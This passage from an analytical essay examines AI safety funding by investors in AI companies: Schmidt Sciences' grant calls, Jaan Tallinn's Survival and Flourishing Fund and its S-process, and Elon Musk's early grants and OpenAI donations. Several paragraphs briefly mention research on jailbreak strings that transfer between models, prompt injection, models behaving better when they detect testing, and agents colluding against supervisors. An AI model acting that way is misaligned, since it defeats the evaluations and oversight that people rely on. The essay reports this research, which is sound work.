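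Schmidt Sciences usually pays for large projects one year at a time, and later payments depend on how well the work follows the plan in the proposal. This is an ordinary way to manage grants, and Schmidt Sciences typically claims no ownership of the results. Still, yearly payments give a researcher with doctoral students to support a reason to keep the funder satisfied every year.

### Some of the projects

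Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, received a grant to study why an attack designed for one AI model often works on others, a project described in the university's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program*. In 2023, he and his colleagues used open-weight models to search for strings of characters that, when added to a forbidden request, made the model answer it. The strings also got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard, although the researchers could not see inside those systems. If different models share a weakness because they learn similar things from similar data, a company could not remove that weakness just by keeping its own model secret.

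Two other projects in the first round deal with test questions that leak into training data. One tries to detect leaks from a model's internal workings instead of its answers, which could help because a correct answer looks the same whether the model memorised it or worked it out. The other project is about what should count as a leak. A model trained on a thousand similar problems may have learned a general method, in which case it would be wrong to dismiss its score as memorisation.

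A project called "Five Nines of Reliability for AI Agents" takes its name from engineers' shorthand for a system that works 99.999 percent of the time. Agents need such a high standard because their errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, it will finish a 100-step task without a mistake only about 37 percent of the time. At 99.999 percent per step, it would succeed about 99.9 percent of the time. This reliability protects users, and companies also need it to sell agents for serious work.

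The 2025 call produced 20 more projects, including one that looks for "Hawthorne effects" in reasoning models. The term comes from studies of factory workers who seemed to change their behaviour because researchers were watching. If a model can tell that it is being tested and behaves better because of it, a good score is weak evidence of how it will behave after release. Governments and companies that rely on dangerous-capability evaluations would have to take that into account.

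Schmidt Sciences' programme page, *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, lists the projects by title but does not summarise their findings. To learn what the $10 million produced, readers have to look for each team's papers.

### Larger grants and new partners in 2026

The grants have become much bigger. In its 2026 call for the Science of Trustworthy AI, Schmidt Sciences offered up to $1 million in one tier and from $1 million to more than $5 million in another, so a single grant could be half as large as the entire first round. It said that it was most interested in the larger projects.

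The 2024 agenda was mainly about how to test models, whereas Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) is organised around misalignment, where a model pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. It asks why models that behave well in training misbehave under new conditions, which measurements would predict this, and how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. It compares frontier AI development to alchemy and calls current alignment techniques insufficient.

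A separate pilot programme offers $300,000 to $1 million per project for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Schmidt Sciences defines deceptive behaviour as a contradiction between what a model says or does and what it internally represents as true or best. It wants tools that can detect this behaviour, steer the model towards honesty, and outperform methods that use only the model's inputs and outputs. Applications closed in May 2026.

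The third call of 2026 concerns groups of AI agents that belong to different owners. Agents that may be safe individually could still collude against the people supervising them, or one agent's failure could spread to the rest. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* lists the foundation's partners as Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google's charitable arm Google.org, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. Grants go up to $1 million, and Schmidt Sciences runs the process.

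The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* lists "philanthropic fit" among the criteria, which means applicants must show that commercial interests are unlikely to solve their problem. This should prevent donors from paying for research that AI companies would have done anyway. However, one of the three papers that inspired the call came from Google DeepMind, and the partners consider the applications jointly. A frontier AI company therefore has a say in what the researchers study and who gets the money, which is more direct influence over the research agenda than a shareholder has.

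### Which risks and evidence the calls invite

Three of the programme's documents list the topics that it will not fund. The lists changed considerably in less than two years.

| Topic | 2024 agenda | 2025 call on reasoning models | 2026 agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and governance | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Weapons and other catastrophic risks | Excluded | Excluded unless related to reasoning models | Direct tests excluded if they need security clearance or dangerous materials |
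| New methods for making models safer | Excluded for the time being | Invited | Invited, except safeguards such as filters |
| Attempts to break a model's safeguards | Excluded | Excluded if people carry them out | Excluded unless they add to the basic science of robustness |

Schmidt Sciences gave reasons for most of the 2024 exclusions, but not for excluding catastrophic risk. It regarded attacks on safeguards as engineering rather than basic science, and it expected the testing research to produce ideas for safer models. It called ethics and policy "hugely important" but left them to separate grants by itself and others.

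The staff applied the list flexibly. It excluded cybersecurity capabilities, but the first round included a project on benchmarks for AI agents and cybersecurity, and another on defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads.

One prediction was that investor-donors would favour research on risks that companies can fix, such as a model that helps to make biological weapons. The 2024 agenda goes against this prediction by excluding biological weapons risks, which is surprising because Schmidt emphasised them in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published a month after the programme's launch. He may have thought that governments should run tests involving pathogens. It is at least as likely that the scientists at Schmidt Sciences chose the topics without much reference to his policy views.

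There is also little sign that the programme favours methods that need a company's cooperation. OpenAI's credits are useful, but outside researchers can rarely look inside OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, so most of the interpretability work will probably use open-weight models. The 2026 agenda excludes constitutional classifiers, a type of filter that Anthropic developed. An investor trying to subsidise Anthropic's research would have had little reason to exclude them.

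The evidence better supports the prediction that investor-donors prefer testing to limits on development. None of the calls invites work on a pause, legal liability or how a government could enforce a cap on training. The stated purpose of the 2026 call is to understand and control the risks of frontier AI "while enabling their trustworthy deployment", which assumes that companies will keep releasing models.

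US law partly explains this, because it tightly restricts lobbying by private foundations, and Schmidt Sciences forbids lobbying in its grants. But studying how to verify a pause is research, not lobbying. A better explanation may be that a technical research programme has little need for policy proposals. Work on market power is also missing, as predicted, probably for the same reason.

Almost all the evidence sought in the calls comes from experiments on models. The 2026 agenda includes questions about when developers have an incentive to reveal what their models can do, and how tests should allow for developers knowing more than evaluators. Otherwise it contains little about the companies' own conduct, such as whether they follow their safety policies or delay a release after a bad result, so researchers in this programme could produce excellent tests without learning whether anyone acts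 on them.

Schmidt Sciences funds work on some of the missing subjects, including harms that no filter can fix, through AI2050, which is separate from its safety programme. AI2050 gives fellowships to researchers who work on problems that society must solve to benefit from AI by 2050. It awarded $18 million in November 2025 and named another 28 fellows in October 2026. Schmidt Sciences' *Awardees* lists the economist David Autor, who studies how technology affects jobs, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who works on AI governance.

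### The size of Schmidt's AI holdings

The best recent account of Schmidt's AI investments is a Bloomberg story that The Straits Times carried in October 2026. It reported that he put tens of millions of dollars into Anthropic in 2021 and owns about one percent of it. He also has stakes in Mistral AI; Reflection AI, an American start-up that develops open-weight models; and World Labs, which builds models of three-dimensional spaces. Nobody has reported the size of those three stakes. It is not known whether he has sold any Anthropic shares, and both he and Anthropic declined to comment.

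One percent of Anthropic was worth about $17.5 billion after its first day on the stock market. A 0.06 percent change in the share price, less than six cents a share, would change the value of that holding by about $10 million, which is as much as the entire first round of safety grants cost.

The one percent figure is approximate and dates from before the listing. If "tens of millions" means at least $20 million, Schmidt's investment would have bought at least 3 percent of the company in 2021. His stake must have shrunk since, through later share issues, his own sales or both. The listing may have diluted it further. If all 980 million shares on offer were new, a one percent stake would have become about 0.95 percent, worth around $16.5 billion.

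These figures measure Schmidt's financial stake, not its effect on his giving, and they would be the same for a donor who never thought about his shares. It also seems unlikely that a $370,000 university project could predictably change Anthropic's value. Proof that every leading model deceives its users might drive customers away from all of them, or it might send more customers to Anthropic, which has a reputation for caution. A shareholder who wanted to raise the share price would do better to spend $10 million on lobbying than on studies of flawed benchmarks.

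### Grantees with ties to AI companies

Kolter sits on OpenAI's board. According to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, he chairs the committee that oversees safety and security throughout OpenAI. Schmidt Sciences, which funds some of his research, is the charity of a shareholder in OpenAI's main rival.

Kolter's conflict of interest probably matters more here than Schmidt's. If he discovered an attack that worked especially well on OpenAI's models, his duty to the company as a director could conflict with his duty to the public as a scientist. But few people know as much about attacks on language models, and that expertise makes him both a strong applicant and a useful member of a safety committee. Schmidt Sciences mentioned his board seat when it announced the grant, so readers could take it into account.

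Schmidt also funds critics of the AI industry. One grant went to Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI at the Mila institute in Quebec and one of the best-known critics of the race between AI companies. In 2023 Bengio signed the call for a six-month pause, which Schmidt opposed. Stuart Russell, who also signed it, is an AI2050 fellow.

Bengio's grant appears to be for a guardrail, a separate model that would check a frontier model's behaviour. The guardrail is a step towards what he calls a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. Schmidt Sciences was willing to support a critic, but for technical work that AI companies could adopt rather than for his arguments about slowing them down. Bengio and Kolter also advise the Alignment Project, a British-led research fund that Schmidt Sciences joined in July 2025, according to Schmidt Sciences (2025).

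Some other connections are closer to Schmidt's own interests. Hendrycks is an AI2050 fellow, has co-written with Schmidt, and supplies computing power to the safety programme. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and AI2050 awardee, co-founded World Labs, in which Schmidt has invested. The list of awardees doesn't date her award, which may have come before World Labs was founded in 2024.

It is less clear who advises the programme. Its official page lists no advisory board, but a copy of the page on Granted AI, a website that lists grants, shows one that includes a member of OpenAI's technical staff. The copy does not explain what the advisers do.

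### Rules on conflicts of interest

Schmidt Sciences publishes rules of conduct but does not appear to publish a separate conflict-of-interest policy. Its *Professional Ethics & Code of Conduct Policy*, last updated in March 2026, applies to grantees, advisers, reviewers and other outsiders. The policy requires honesty and transparency and forbids fabrication, plagiarism and harassment. It has no section on financial interests, but it directs them to meet the standards of the Singapore Statement, a 2010 international code under which researchers should disclose conflicts of interest in their proposals, publications and reviews.

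The policy excludes employees, whose contracts set their obligations, and it has no provision for founders. The public therefore cannot tell whether programme staff may own AI shares, or whether anyone tells the outside reviewers what Schmidt owns. Private rules on both points may exist.

Other funders have published more about how they handle conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy published a summary of rules that required staff to disclose relevant interests and barred them from trading in companies on a restricted list. The summary did not mention its donors' investments. A similar policy at Schmidt Sciences would cover the staff's shares but not Schmidt's stake in Anthropic.

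### The shortage of other money

Schmidt Sciences defends the programme mainly by arguing that few others would pay for this work. Michael Belinsky, who leads it, said at the launch that philanthropists, companies and governments underfunded the science of AI safety. AI companies do most of the safety research on the largest models, but they have more reason to spend on products than on basic knowledge that rivals could use for free. Universities could do that research, but often lack the computing power and access to models.

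The argument is a convincing reason to make the grants. A scientist who turned down Schmidt's money might have had to drop the project or take money from an AI company, which would be a more serious conflict of interest. Bengio, Kolter and the teams studying flawed tests are also free to publish results that embarrass Anthropic.

But the shortage of funders also gives Schmidt Sciences more influence over what researchers study. In a field with many funders, a researcher whose topic one funder excludes can apply to another. If Belinsky is right about how few funders there are, some researchers will instead change their topics to fit Schmidt Sciences' call for proposals, and a university department that wants grants of up to $5 million may start hiring people who already work on the subjects listed in the call.

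## Jaan Tallinn's policy of investing in AI companies and spending the proceeds on safety

Jaan Tallinn has invested in AI companies for more than a decade while warning that AI could wipe out humanity. At first he hoped to steer the companies from the inside. In 2023 he said this had failed, and he has since defended the investments mainly as a way to pay for AI safety work. He makes many of his grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where a changing group of advisers helps divide his money.

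### From DeepMind to "Plan A failed"

Tallinn was probably worried about AI before he invested in it. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, traced Tallinn's concern to an early investment in DeepMind, the London company that Google bought in 2014. Semafor dates it to March 2009, when he spent four hours in an airport restaurant with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. DeepMind was founded in 2010, so Semafor's account supports the view that he invested because he was worried.

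Tallinn joined DeepMind's board and later invested more than $100 million in more than 100 start-ups. He wanted to "displace money that doesn't care", on the assumption that a careful investor who fills a funding round keeps a careless one out. He had doubts about Anthropic when he led its first large round in 2021. He told Semafor that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but that it was also "proliferation", because one more competitor could make the others hurry. Instead of taking a board seat himself, he argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI.

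Tallinn has also made a gift to a company he partly owned, Faculty AI, a British firm that builds AI systems for businesses and government. Kahn reported that Tallinn's investment company, Metaplanet Holdings, held just under 9 percent of Faculty. Tallinn gave the firm cryptocurrency worth about $750,000 to study problems such as bias and opaque decisions. The gift was an odd mixture of charity and investment, but a poor way to make money, since even if it had raised Faculty's value dollar for dollar, his stake would have gained only about nine cents for each dollar he gave.

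Tallinn's attempt to steer AI companies as an investor was tested in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause for six months. Anthropic did not sign, and its co-founder Jack Clark said the company never signs petitions. "Plan A failed," Tallinn told Semafor. He complained that people in the industry worried in private but avoided taking public steps to address the problem. He still thought Anthropic was more careful than its rivals, but he was no longer sure that anyone should be building models like theirs, and he wanted governments to cap the computing power used in training.

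### The later defence

On LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, Tallinn later described his policy as roughly "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He gave three reasons. First, prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have started without him, probably with venture capital. Second, he gives more when he is richer. Third, his giving matters most if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares should be worth the most.

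Tallinn's old and new arguments for investing both assume that somebody else would have bought the shares. In the old argument, his investment did good because he would be a better owner than whoever he displaced. After he concluded that owners like him could not steer the companies, the assumption implied only that his investment did no harm, and the benefit had to come from what he did with the profits.

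Accounts differ on how the deal began. Semafor reported that Tallinn contacted Dario Amodei on hearing that he was leaving OpenAI, while Forbes.kz reported that Amodei approached Tallinn. Tallinn's claim that his investment changed little is probably right about the money, since several other companies started by former OpenAI staff raised venture capital from the beginning, and $124 million was not hard for Amodei to raise in 2021. But Tallinn concedes that Anthropic may have found it easier to recruit its first employees because it could point to investors who shared their worries. An ordinary venture fund could not have offered that, so his claim is less convincing about recruitment than about funding.

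### Mission hedging

The third reason is an example of mission hedging, in which a donor buys assets that should rise in value in the situations where his cause most needs money. Let R be what one invested dollar has become by the time he gives it away, and let v be the good that each dollar of grants then does. The good he can expect from investing a dollar is the average of v times R:

E[vR] = E[v]E[R] + Cov(v,R)

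E is the average over possible futures. The covariance, Cov(v,R), is positive when v and R tend to be high in the same futures. An investor who cared only about returns would look at E[R] and ignore the covariance.

Suppose that fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and that the numbers are these:

| | Fast AI | Slow AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a dollar put into AI shares (R) | 3 | 0.5 | 1.75 |
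| Good done by each dollar of grants (v) | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Good done by a dollar put into AI shares (vR) | 6 | 0.5 | 3.25 |
| Good done by a dollar kept in cash | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

AI shares do more than twice as much good as cash. Their higher average return accounts for 1.125 of the 1.75 difference, and any other asset with the same average return would provide that much. The remaining 0.625 comes from the covariance, and only this part justifies buying AI shares in particular.

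There is some evidence that v has risen as AI has advanced. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund three times, struggled to find worthy applicants in 2021, but by 2025 there were more good ones than the fund could support (Mowshowitz 2025, *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*).

But a boom in AI shares also enriches other donors. Anthropic's seven co-founders were worth about $20 billion each after the listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* (2026), and they have promised to give most of it away. If a large part goes to AI safety, Tallinn's extra dollar will do less good in the future he is hedging against. Suppose this cut v in the fast world from 2 to 0.75. AI shares would still beat cash, by 1.375 to 0.875, but only because of their higher return. The covariance would be negative, so the argument for choosing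 AI shares over other profitable investments would fail.

### Whether he can sell in time

The example also assumes that Tallinn can sell his shares while grants can still help. If he cannot sell in time in the fast world, his dollar does no good there and the average falls from 3.25 to 0.25, a sixth of the figure for cash. With these numbers, the shares match or beat cash only if he has at least a 42 percent chance of selling in time.

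Before the listing, Tallinn called illiquidity a big constraint on his giving and said that his policy "does not work too well" if very powerful AI arrives very soon. This is a large concession because the fast world accounts for 3 of the 3.25 in the example, so a hedge that fails there is worth very little.

For years Tallinn's grants depended more on cryptocurrency than on AI shares. In 2020 he made a five-year pledge to give away annually at least the value of 20,000 ether, a cryptocurrency, at its lowest price that year. He made $4.3 million in grants in 2020 (*Jaan Tallinn's 2020 Philanthropy Overview*) and $22 million in 2021, against a commitment of $14.4 million (*Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview*). In the last year of the pledge he gave $51 million against a commitment of $42 million (Tallinn, 2025, *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*). Kahn reported in 2020 that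 Tallinn kept most of his wealth in cryptocurrency. It is much easier to sell than shares in a private company, but its price is not closely tied to progress in AI, so it provides little of the covariance on which his argument relies.

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 gave Tallinn's shares a daily price and many potential buyers. Ten days later, Forbes.kz reported that Anthropic had made him a billionaire. Early investors usually agree not to sell for some months after a listing, and each of the fund's grant rounds takes six to eight months. Much of the money from his shares therefore could not reach researchers before late 2027.

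That is slow given Tallinn's own forecast. In December 2026 he told the BBC that he expects "extinction in the next few years" if humans do not keep AI under control (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*). A donor who believes this has little reason to hold shares for long. Yet when a reader asked him in 2025 how he would spend down his fortune, he said he had "no plan". He was unsure how soon advanced AI would come, and said that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it wasn't obvious what to spend it on.

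The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026, which is at most 4 percent of a billion-dollar fortune. At that pace, Tallinn would not spend all of his Anthropic gains in the few years he thinks are left. A sharp rise in his grants in 2027 and 2028 would be the best evidence that he is following his policy.

### How the fund divides the money

The fund calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process". Advisers called recommenders estimate how valuable each grant would be, and software turns their estimates into a budget.

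1. Tallinn publishes his priorities, and he and the fund draw up a list of possible recommenders. In 2025 twelve people served.
2. Organisations apply. To be sure of consideration, an applicant needs a small early grant from a "speculator", a trusted person with a budget to hand out. Tallinn gave one of them, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, $200,000 to distribute as he saw fit, according to Aaronson (2022), in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!*.
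3. Each recommender estimates how much good an applicant would do with its first dollar, how quickly the benefit of further dollars would fall, and at what point more money would be useless.
4. The recommenders meet, argue about the applicants on which they disagree most, and revise their numbers.
5. Tallinn enters numbers of his own, which express how much he wants to defer to each recommender.
6. The software simulates the recommenders spending the money in small amounts. At each turn, one of them gives to whichever applicant now has the highest value on his or her list, after counting what the others have already given.
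7. Tallinn can make final adjustments before the fund publishes the grants.

In this example, two recommenders, Anna and Ben, have $400,000 for three charities and take turns giving $100,000 at a time. The table shows how much each recommender values a charity's first, second and third $100,000.

| Charity | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Testing laboratory | 10, 6, 2 | 4, 2, 0 |
| Law clinic | 5, 3, 1 | 6, 3, 0 |
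| Protest group | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 7, 5 |

Anna starts with the laboratory and Ben with the protest group. On their second turns, Anna still prefers the laboratory (6) to the clinic (5), and Ben still prefers the protest group (7) to the clinic (6). The laboratory and the protest group therefore get $200,000 each, although Anna considers the protest group worthless. Both recommenders think well of the clinic, but it gets nothing.

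The fund intends this result. It would rather support projects that excite at least one recommender than projects that everyone finds acceptable, which helps unusual or controversial applicants. In 2025 it softened the effect by adding a simulated recommender that uses the average of the recommenders' numbers. In the example, the simulated recommender would give the next $100,000 to the law clinic. In the actual 2025 round, the simulated recommender directed $3.58 million of the $34.33 million the fund recommended, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

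### Where Tallinn's own judgment remains

Tallinn does much less of the judging of individual applicants under the S-process, but he still has a lot of control over whose judgment counts. Suppose he trusted Anna three times as much as Ben and gave her three of the four turns. The laboratory would still get $200,000, but the clinic would get $100,000, and Tallinn would have halved the protest group's grant to $100,000 without looking at its application.

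The 2025 results suggest that this control matters. The fund had six recommenders in its main group, three who focused on fairness, and three who focused on freedom, which includes preventing AI from concentrating power in governments or companies. It had expected the freedom group to direct $2 million to $4 million. That group directed $13.99 million, almost as much as the main group, while the fairness group directed only $1.8 million. The recommenders' own numbers must explain some of this, but Tallinn's decisions about whom to trust probably explain much of it too.

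Tallinn also influences the beginning and end of the process. He or a fund adviser chooses the speculators, and more than 95 percent of the applications that the fund evaluated in past rounds had received a speculator's grant. Recommenders can admit other applicants but rarely do. After a round, he may make grants that the process did not endorse. Granted AI lists him as a member of the fund's Initiative Committee, which makes grants without applications. He has said that about half of his giving does not appear on the fund's public list of grants.

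The recommenders also have conflicts of interest, since many of them work in the small field they are judging. In the 2021 round they had to declare these conflicts, stay out of discussions of the organisations concerned, and leave those grants to others. The rule seems to have still worked in 2025. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who run MIRI, both sat in the main group, which gave MIRI only $46,000, while the freedom group gave it $1,561,000. But three of that year's twelve recommenders stayed anonymous, so outsiders cannot make the same comparison for them.

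Recommenders' lack of time may be a bigger weakness than bias. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, a former recommender complained that the work took far more than the roughly 30 hours the fund had promised. For one task, recommenders had an hour to glance at 150 to 200 applications and score each from 0 to 4, which allows about 20 seconds per application. Recommenders in such a hurry are likely to rely on reputation and personal acquaintance, which favours groups that Tallinn's circle already knows. The same critic liked the basic idea, because it lets several people with different views each get their best projects funded.

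Even so, the process leaves Tallinn less involved in choosing his grants than most donors are. The fund names most of the recommenders and shows how much each group of them directed to each organisation. Schmidt Sciences publishes its calls for proposals and its grantees, but no comparable record of how it chose the grantees.

### What the fund has paid for

The Survival and Flourishing Fund granted about $16 million in 2022 and about $41 million in 2024. Its round in the second half of 2023 came to $21.29 million, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. Some earlier rounds included other donors' money, but Tallinn was the only funder in 2025. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) reports that about $29 million of that year's $34.33 million went to work on AI and $2.5 million to protection against biological threats.

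Nearly $10 million of the 2025 money was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if an organisation raises money from others. The table shows the grants most relevant to testing AI, monitoring AI companies and stopping AI development.

| Organisation | Main activity | Recommended in 2025 | Of which matching pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Tests what AI models can do on their own | $548,000 | $428,000 |
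| Palisade Research | Tests whether AI agents can hack or escape control | $1,133,000 | $928,000 |
| FAR AI | Studies weaknesses in models and their safeguards | $919,000 | $719,000 |
| AI Lab Watch | Tracks AI companies' safety practices | $371,000 | None |
| SaferAI | Rates AI companies' handling of risk | $311,000 | $111,000 |
| MIRI | Argues for an international halt to the race towards superhuman AI | $1,607,000 | $1,392,000 |

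MIRI was offered about three times as much as METR, the opposite of what one would expect if investor-donors preferred testing to limits on development. Only two organisations were offered more than MIRI. The largest recommendation, $2,035,000, went to the AI Futures Project, best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race between AI companies may end in human extinction. Tallinn was already giving to MIRI before Anthropic existed, so he did not choose it to balance his Anthropic shares, and he has continued to support it while owning them.

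Tallinn's published priorities have included liability laws, speed limits on AI development, certification of data centres and a global off-switch for AI. In 2024 the fund ran a separate grant round for devices attached to AI chips that could let governments check whether developers were obeying such limits. The grants to AI Lab Watch and SaferAI also fund work on AI companies' own conduct, which Schmidt's programme mostly leaves out.

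Some campaigners think the fund is still too gentle. PauseAI US, which organises protests for a pause, wrote in an appeal on the donation site Manifund that the fund's main round "did us dirty". The group does not appear in the fund's published table for 2025. One critic told Tallinn that his priorities were complicated enough for companies to find loopholes, and that he should help local residents block new data centres instead. Tallinn agreed that his list of priorities needed an update and passed the criticism on to the people drafting it.

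### Objections to the investments

Even if Tallinn makes his grants carefully, one objection to his buying the shares is that an investment endorses the company. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, said that he declined a chance to invest in Anthropic because he did not want to signal approval of its plans or take part in something he thought would increase the risk of catastrophe. He also feared that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company.

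Tallinn replied that the worry about signalling approval had made him hesitate too, and that he had discussed it with Yudkowsky and Soares at the time. But he doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had declined. A critic suggested that he could at least publish his concerns about a company before investing, so that engineers thinking of working there could read them. This would have taken little effort, and it would have helped in Anthropic's case, since he was already worried about proliferation in 2021 but told the public only two years later.

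Another objection is that shareholders find it hard to criticise their own company. Tallinn's record is fairly strong evidence against this, at least in his case. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute went beyond its 2023 letter and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. In December 2026, less than three weeks after Anthropic's listing, Tallinn himself told the BBC that the process of using AI to build more capable AI "needs to stop". Dina reports that he also described the Trump administration's decision to stop the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models as a step in the right direction, even though keeping the model off the market could lower the value of his shares.

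Tallinn would let companies keep selling their current models during a moratorium, so his position would cost Anthropic less than it first appears. Anthropic would keep its customers, and rivals that have fallen behind could not train better models. But investors who valued the company at $1.75 trillion were surely counting on models it hasn't built yet, so a long moratorium would probably cost Tallinn a lot of money.

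Wei Dai's worry that owning shares could bias Tallinn is harder to dismiss. Tallinn's harshest remarks are about the industry as a whole, and he told Semafor that Anthropic was "way more safety conscious" than any other laboratory he had seen. Many people who own no shares agree with him, but a biased owner would also say this.

The most serious objection is that his money helped speed up the race. The mission-hedging formula includes only the good that grants do, so any harm from the investment must be subtracted. In the earlier example, buying AI shares is worse than holding cash if the purchase does more than 1.75 units of harm per dollar. Tallinn answers that the harm was close to zero because other investors would have replaced him.

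That answer works better for one investor than for a group. If everyone worried about AI reasons that their own refusal would change nothing, they all invest, and a new company gets their money and the benefit of their reputations. Tallinn accepts this criticism as fair when he considers his choice as a policy for people like him. Wei Dai declined to invest on ordinary ethical grounds instead, because he doubts that his decisions are linked closely enough to other people's for such reasoning to apply.

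The net effect of Tallinn's investment on safety therefore depends largely on how much investors like him helped Anthropic recruit, which Tallinn himself says is unclear. If talented researchers would have joined anyway, the investment did little harm to safety and earned him a fortune to spend on it. But if his name helped attract them, and Anthropic then pushed its rivals to move faster, a billion dollars in grants may not make up for the harm.

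Now that Anthropic is listed, Tallinn can sell his shares on the stock market, where the buyer pays him rather than the company. Whether he sells or keeps them therefore has little effect on Anthropic, but selling would remove his conflict of interest and give the fund money it could use immediately.

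## Elon Musk as safety donor and AI company owner

In 2015 Elon Musk paid for one of the first large programmes of AI safety research, eight years before he founded xAI. Unlike Schmidt and Tallinn, who own shares in AI companies that other people run, Musk runs xAI himself, so he could gain directly from a rule that slowed its competitors. He can also decide how carefully xAI tests its models.

### The 2015 grant programme

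In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had helped found, published an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI reliable and beneficial. Leading researchers from Facebook, IBM, Microsoft and DeepMind signed it. Musk said he agreed with them and gave the institute $10 million. CSER (2015), a Cambridge research centre that Musk advised, reported that most of the money was for technical research and the rest for fields such as economics, law and ethics.

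Nearly 300 teams applied in the first round and 37 won grants, according to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Musk capped his share of the round at $6 million. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, added $1,186,000 because it thought the institute would otherwise have to reject good proposals.

The institute chose the projects in two stages. Reviewers read the initial applications, and a panel met in June to decide among the finalists. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, sat on the panel as an adviser to Open Philanthropy. He argued for 11 proposals in the first stage, of which 10 advanced and four won grants. Neither funder's account describes Musk as having any part in choosing projects. He mainly influenced the timetable, by requiring the institute to spend his money evenly over three years. That made shorter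 projects hard to fund until Open Philanthropy's money arrived.

The programme covered far more subjects than Schmidt's does. Three teams studied how to infer what people want from their behaviour. Other grants paid for work on AI that explains its decisions, human control of autonomous weapons, AI's economic effects, and who should pay when an autonomous machine causes harm. The last subject was relevant to Musk's own business, because Tesla was developing self-driving features. The philosopher Nick Bostrom received the largest grant, $1.5 million for a centre on AI policy at Oxford and Cambridge.

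The programme may have lost some good applicants because its budgets were small. The institute told finalists that requests under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong teams withdrew between the rounds. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) suggests this may partly explain why deep learning, the method behind today's models, was under-represented.

After 18 months, the institute counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. Daniel Dewey, who had helped run the programme and then joined Open Philanthropy, thought four projects were especially likely to help the field grow. Open Philanthropy considered another nine promising, but it had become more worried that some researchers were relabelling work they would have done anyway. Its judgments were tentative, and Dewey was partly assessing his own work.

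Jacob Steinhardt used his grant to support a workshop at a major machine learning conference in 2016, and Open Philanthropy thought the workshop had helped the field. AI Impacts, a project that studies when and how advanced AI might arrive, received $49,310. Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that this was roughly enough for a part-time researcher for a year. Paul Christiano proposed to study AI systems that act as a human overseer would have. He became a pioneer of training models on human feedback, now a standard method, though he might have done so without the grant.

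### DeepMind and OpenAI

Musk's first known investment in an AI company was in DeepMind. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis told him in 2012 that superintelligent machines could threaten humanity. Musk then invested $5 million as a way to monitor the company, according to Walter Isaacson's biography, excerpted in TIME. He told CNBC in 2014 that he made such investments to "keep an eye on what's going on" and wasn't looking for a return, according to Benzinga.

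Tallinn invested in DeepMind for a similar reason, but Musk also worried about who would control it. When Google wanted to buy the company, he urged Hassabis to refuse. According to Isaacson's account, as reported by Fortune (2023), Musk said, "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry," referring to Google co-founder Larry Page. Google still bought DeepMind in 2014.

In December 2015 Musk founded OpenAI as a nonprofit with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, partly so that someone other than Google would develop highly capable AI. His later lawsuit against OpenAI produced an unusually good record of what he gave. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* lists these facts as undisputed:

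- He gave about $38 million in all.
- He gave $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million for office rent between September 2016 and September 2020.
- He made his last payment on 14 September 2020, more than two years after leaving the board.

Musk conceded on the stand that he had said he would commit up to $1 billion. In a 2023 post, he put his donations at about $100 million, a figure his deposition indicated was mistaken. He told the court that he thought $38 million was "a lot of money". He said he stopped giving because he had lost faith in the project.

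Most of Musk's donations to OpenAI passed through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity or, earlier, through another charity. OpenAI (2025) argued that the money was therefore legally no longer his, so he had no right to sue over it. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let the case go to trial. If courts accepted this argument, other donors who give through such funds would find it harder to enforce a charity's promise about how it will use their money.

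In 2017 the founders decided that OpenAI needed more capital than donors could provide. Musk proposed attaching it to Tesla, which would fund it "as its cash cow", and under another plan he would have had sole control at first. He called this standard practice and said new investors would have diluted his power. When the talks failed, he told the others to stay a nonprofit or "go do something on your own". Brockman assured him that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, but wrote privately that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit from him". Musk therefore had a real grievance, although he too had been willing to consider a for-profit OpenAI.

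### The pause letter and the founding of xAI

Musk's call for a pause and his new company came within weeks of each other:

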